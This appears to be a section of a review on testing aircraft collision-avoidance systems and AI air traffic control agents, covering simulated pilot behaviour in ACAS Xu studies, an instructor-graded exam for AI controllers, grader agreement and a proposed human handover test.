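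Pilots using the third display, which showed every alert at its proper level, lost well clear in 34% of conflicts, compared with 39% for pilots whose display hid both serious levels. This small difference supports the idea that the alerts had lost their value, although only six pilots used each display, too few to rule out a moderate effect. A cleaner test would keep the traffic and displays the same and vary only the share of false alarms.

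The experiment suggests that extra deferrals can do harm in deferral policies generally. Lowering the threshold for an alert catches more real conflicts, but it may slow the response to all of them. Risk–coverage curves and fast-time simulations with fixed response times show only the benefit.

### Changing the simulated pilot

Stroeve writes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that validation studies have paid limited attention to variation in pilot behaviour. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) measured how much this variation matters by changing the simulated pilot while keeping the system the same.

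The system was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Starting a few minutes ahead, it shows pilots which headings and climb or descent rates to avoid in order to stay well clear of other aircraft. If a collision threatens, it issues resolution advisories, which are direct instructions such as "climb" or "turn left".

Stroeve and colleagues simulated 72 encounters between two aircraft that both carried ACAS Xu and would have collided if neither pilot had acted. They tried 15 combinations of pilot behaviour, running each encounter once with perfect sensors and ten times with random sensor errors. The table shows six of the combinations. "Consults" means the pilot spends an extra 10 seconds talking to air traffic control.

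| What the pilot follows | Losses of well clear, perfect sensors | Losses of well clear, sensor errors | Near mid-air collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and advisories | 1.4% | 0.8% | None |
| The same, but only climbs or descends | 12.5% | 4.6% | None |
| The same, but only turns | 13.9% | 11.8% | With sensor errors |
| Guidance and advisories, consults | 8.3% | 3.9% | None |
| Guidance only, consults | 9.7% | 4.2% | With perfect sensors |
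| Advisories only | 75.0% | 69.4% | None |

Staying well clear depends most on whether the pilot acts on the early guidance. Pilots who wait for an advisory lose well clear in about seven encounters out of ten. Among pilots who follow the guidance, those who only turn or who stop to consult have several times as many losses as those who respond quickly in both dimensions. Each result with perfect sensors comes from 72 encounters, so a single loss is 1.4%, but the runs with sensor errors show the same pattern.

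The pilots rank differently by near mid-air collisions than by losses of well clear. With perfect sensors, the pilot who followed only advisories lost well clear in 54 of 72 encounters but had no near mid-air collisions. The pilot who consulted and then followed only the guidance lost well clear in 7, but at least one of those became a near mid-air collision. This makes sense because the advisories exist to prevent collisions at the last moment. An evaluator who reports only losses of well clear could therefore recommend the wrong training.

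None of these percentages is a risk ratio for real traffic. The 72 encounters cover a regular grid of speeds and angles, regardless of how common each encounter is, and Stroeve and colleagues say that a full validation would need far more encounters. The comparison between pilots is more reliable than any single figure.

Faster responses sometimes made the outcome worse. In one encounter, both pilots followed the guidance exactly. When they took about 14.5 seconds to respond, the aircraft weaved a little and then passed each other. When they took 4.5 seconds, each aircraft turned away, turned back as soon as the guidance allowed it, met the other aircraft again and turned away once more. This cycle was still going when the simulation ended. By then the two aircraft had flown a combined 53,400 extra feet horizontally, compared with 16,800 feet when the pilots responded more slowly. Random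 sensor errors broke the cycle in seven of ten runs.

Stroeve and colleagues call this a livelock and doubt that human pilots would keep it up. A person would notice after a few turns that the manoeuvre wasn't working. The result therefore reflects weaknesses in both the guidance, which ignores each aircraft's intended route, and the simulated pilot, which doesn't learn from previous attempts.

Real pilots change their behaviour during an encounter. In piloted simulations of an early version of ACAS Xu, summarised by Stroeve and colleagues, pilots obeyed 94% of vertical advisories. They also obeyed 94% of the first horizontal advisories, but fewer than half from the fourth update on, apparently because there were so many updates. None of the 15 simulated pilots becomes less compliant in this way, since each follows the same rule throughout. Because ignored alerts can raise a risk ratio so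 much, a response model should let compliance fall as instructions accumulate.

Stroeve and colleagues recommend varying the pilot's behaviour widely in every evaluation. A report would then give a range of risk ratios, including one for slow pilots and one for pilots who ignore some of the advice. If system A beats system B across the whole range, the choice of pilot model doesn't affect which system ranks higher. If the order changes, researchers have to find out which simulated pilot is closest to the real ones.

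A newer system avoids livelock in simulation by sharing both aircraft's planned routes and advising the pilot which way to fly. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, report that simulated pilots using it never lost well clear in a set of encounters where ACAS Xu lost it in 25% of runs. They then showed videos of both systems to nine professional remote pilots. Eight preferred the route advice, and one had no preference. This is useful feedback on the display, but it doesn't show whether people would follow the advice quickly enough under pressure, because the nine pilots only watched videos in which the pilot responded within a second.

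### An exam for artificial air traffic controllers

A pilot deals with one conflict at a time, but an air traffic controller manages a whole sector of airspace, and a good one prevents most conflicts long before an alarm would sound. Counting alarms and losses misses much of that work. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* by giving AI agents the exam that human trainees take. The project is a collaboration between NATS, a British air traffic control provider, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

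Trainees at NATS begin with a five-month course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt these exercises in a digital twin, a computer model of British airspace and its traffic, where agents can practise on them freely. For the exam, each agent controls the traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers haven't seen, while an instructor watches and writes a report on each. A certified assessor then reads the three reports and grades the agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. To pass, the agent must be graded "satisfactory" in all four.

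The two agents tested so far don't learn from data. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths.

| Agent and exam date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

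Falcon failed on safety because, in the assessor's view, it had not ensured separation, although no two aircraft ever came closer than the minimum of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. For instance, if one aircraft has to climb through the level of another, the controller first clears it to 1,000 feet below that level and lets it continue only when the way is free. An agent that clears the whole climb at once and plans to turn the aircraft two minutes later may never let the two get too close, but separation then depends on that turn. The assessor found one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in Hawk's work, again without any loss of separation.

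A test that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks on safety. Ninety minutes without a loss is weak evidence for a job in which losses must be extremely rare, and the instructors learned much more from the same ninety minutes by looking at how the agent kept aircraft apart. The developers also learned what to fix from the instructors' comments. After the first round, Hawk's developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. However, some of its improvement may be specific to the exam if the second round reused the three exercises described in the first round's reports.

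Expert grades are only useful if experts agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between two instructors was 0.59, where 1 means that they put the runs in the same order and 0 that their orders are unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement in the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The two figures are practically the same result, because with seven raters and no ties:

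W = (1 + 6 × average Spearman correlation) ÷ 7 = 0.65

The instructors agreed far more than chance would produce, and they were as consistent about agents as about trainees. But they didn't agree enough to rely on one instructor's grade for one run. The exam reduces this problem by using three runs and a separate assessor, who reads the reasons behind each grade. For a close comparison between two agents, several instructors should grade each run.

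Carvell and colleagues also checked the digital twin by feeding it the instructions that trainees had given in 46 sessions on the college's own simulators and comparing the resulting flight paths with the originals. In the three exams, the average horizontal error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles, and at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of the original path. The researchers inspected the rest by hand. These limits are half the separation minimum, so errors in opposite directions for two aircraft could in principle add up to the full minimum, though errors of the average size would hardly matter. The check shows that the twin reproduces the college simulator, but it doesn't test how closely either one matches real traffic.

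### What a handover test would add

Agents work alone throughout the exam, so it measures the model's errors at full coverage. A deferral policy for air traffic control would need a further test in which the agent hands the sector to a person partway through.

The strict definition of safety would be very useful there. If the agent has ensured separation, the aircraft stay apart while the controller works out what is happening, so the time budget is long. If the agent was relying on a turn two minutes later, the controller has at most two minutes to discover the conflict and solve it. An instructor could therefore grade the traffic at handover as well as the agent's work before it.

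The same standard can define when recovery ends. Recovery time would run from the agent's request until an instructor judges that the controller has ensured separation between every pair of aircraft. Measuring only to the controller's first instruction would miss most of the work, as takeover time does in driving.

The current framework leaves out several things that a controller would need to take over. It doesn't assess communication, and the digital twin fills in the flight strips, which trainees use to record their instructions and look for conflicts. A controller who hasn't written these notes may take longer to understand the traffic. The agent's style could matter too. Carvell and colleagues found that Falcon's solutions were less like the techniques trainees learn than Hawk's were, so a controller might find Falcon's traffic harder to take over, even if its routes were shorter.

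The fairest comparison would be with a handover between two human controllers. A third group could control the sector from the start, which would show how much of any difficulty comes from the traffic rather than the handover. Some handovers should happen when the agent chooses and others at random times, since a policy that defers early may look good only because little is happening yet.

With one handover in each half-hour run, such a test needs 50 hours of simulation per group to observe 100 handovers. Even if all 100 were free of errors, the true error rate could still be 3%. It would make sense to use the instructors' detailed grades as the main outcome and to treat losses of separation as rare but serious extra evidence.

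### Busy sessions and cooperative controllers

Realism is less of a problem here than in a driving simulator. Remote pilots and area controllers already work at screens, so a simulator can reproduce their workplace almost exactly. Simulating crewed aircraft requires more elaborate equipment. Rorie (2023), for example, used a full-motion simulator to test a related collision-avoidance system with six helicopter pilots.

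The surroundings are harder to reproduce. In the study of four displays, Mueller and colleagues told the controllers never to refuse a pilot's request. Real controllers may refuse or be too busy to answer. In Stroeve and colleagues' simulations, consulting a controller for 10 seconds raised the losses about fivefold. The simulator itself can also cause errors. Two of the losses with the Stratway+ display may have happened because the guidance and the simulated aircraft used different assumptions about how the aircraft turns.

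The pilots also knew to expect conflicts, which shortens response times in aircraft as it does in cars. Each pilot in the airport study dealt with about 30 alerting aircraft in less than four hours. Mueller and colleagues cite an estimate of less than one encounter per five flight hours with aircraft that have no transponder, a device that reports an aircraft's position or altitude by radio. In 24 of the 60 encounters with less than 10 seconds of warning, their own pilots avoided a loss because they had watched the coloured bands move towards their heading and had a manoeuvre ready before the alert. A pilot five hours into a quiet flight is less likely to be watching the bands.

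Longer sessions with few encounters would give more realistic response times, but each data point would take much more session time. A more efficient approach is to compare displays in busy sessions, where participants' alertness improves the results for every display, and use a smaller number of quiet sessions to check the delays in the response model.

Even a realistic simulator can't reveal failures in situations that its scenarios leave out. The failure to alert pilots about diverging aircraft was discovered only because some pilots happened to fly into that situation. Recorded traffic makes such gaps less likely because it contains combinations that no scenario author would think of, but it covers only the kinds of traffic that existed at the time. For example, Wu and Lee's radar tracks from 2012 can show how a drone gets past a light aircraft whose pilot does nothing to avoid it, but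 they can't produce a livelock, which requires two aircraft that both respond to the same guidance.
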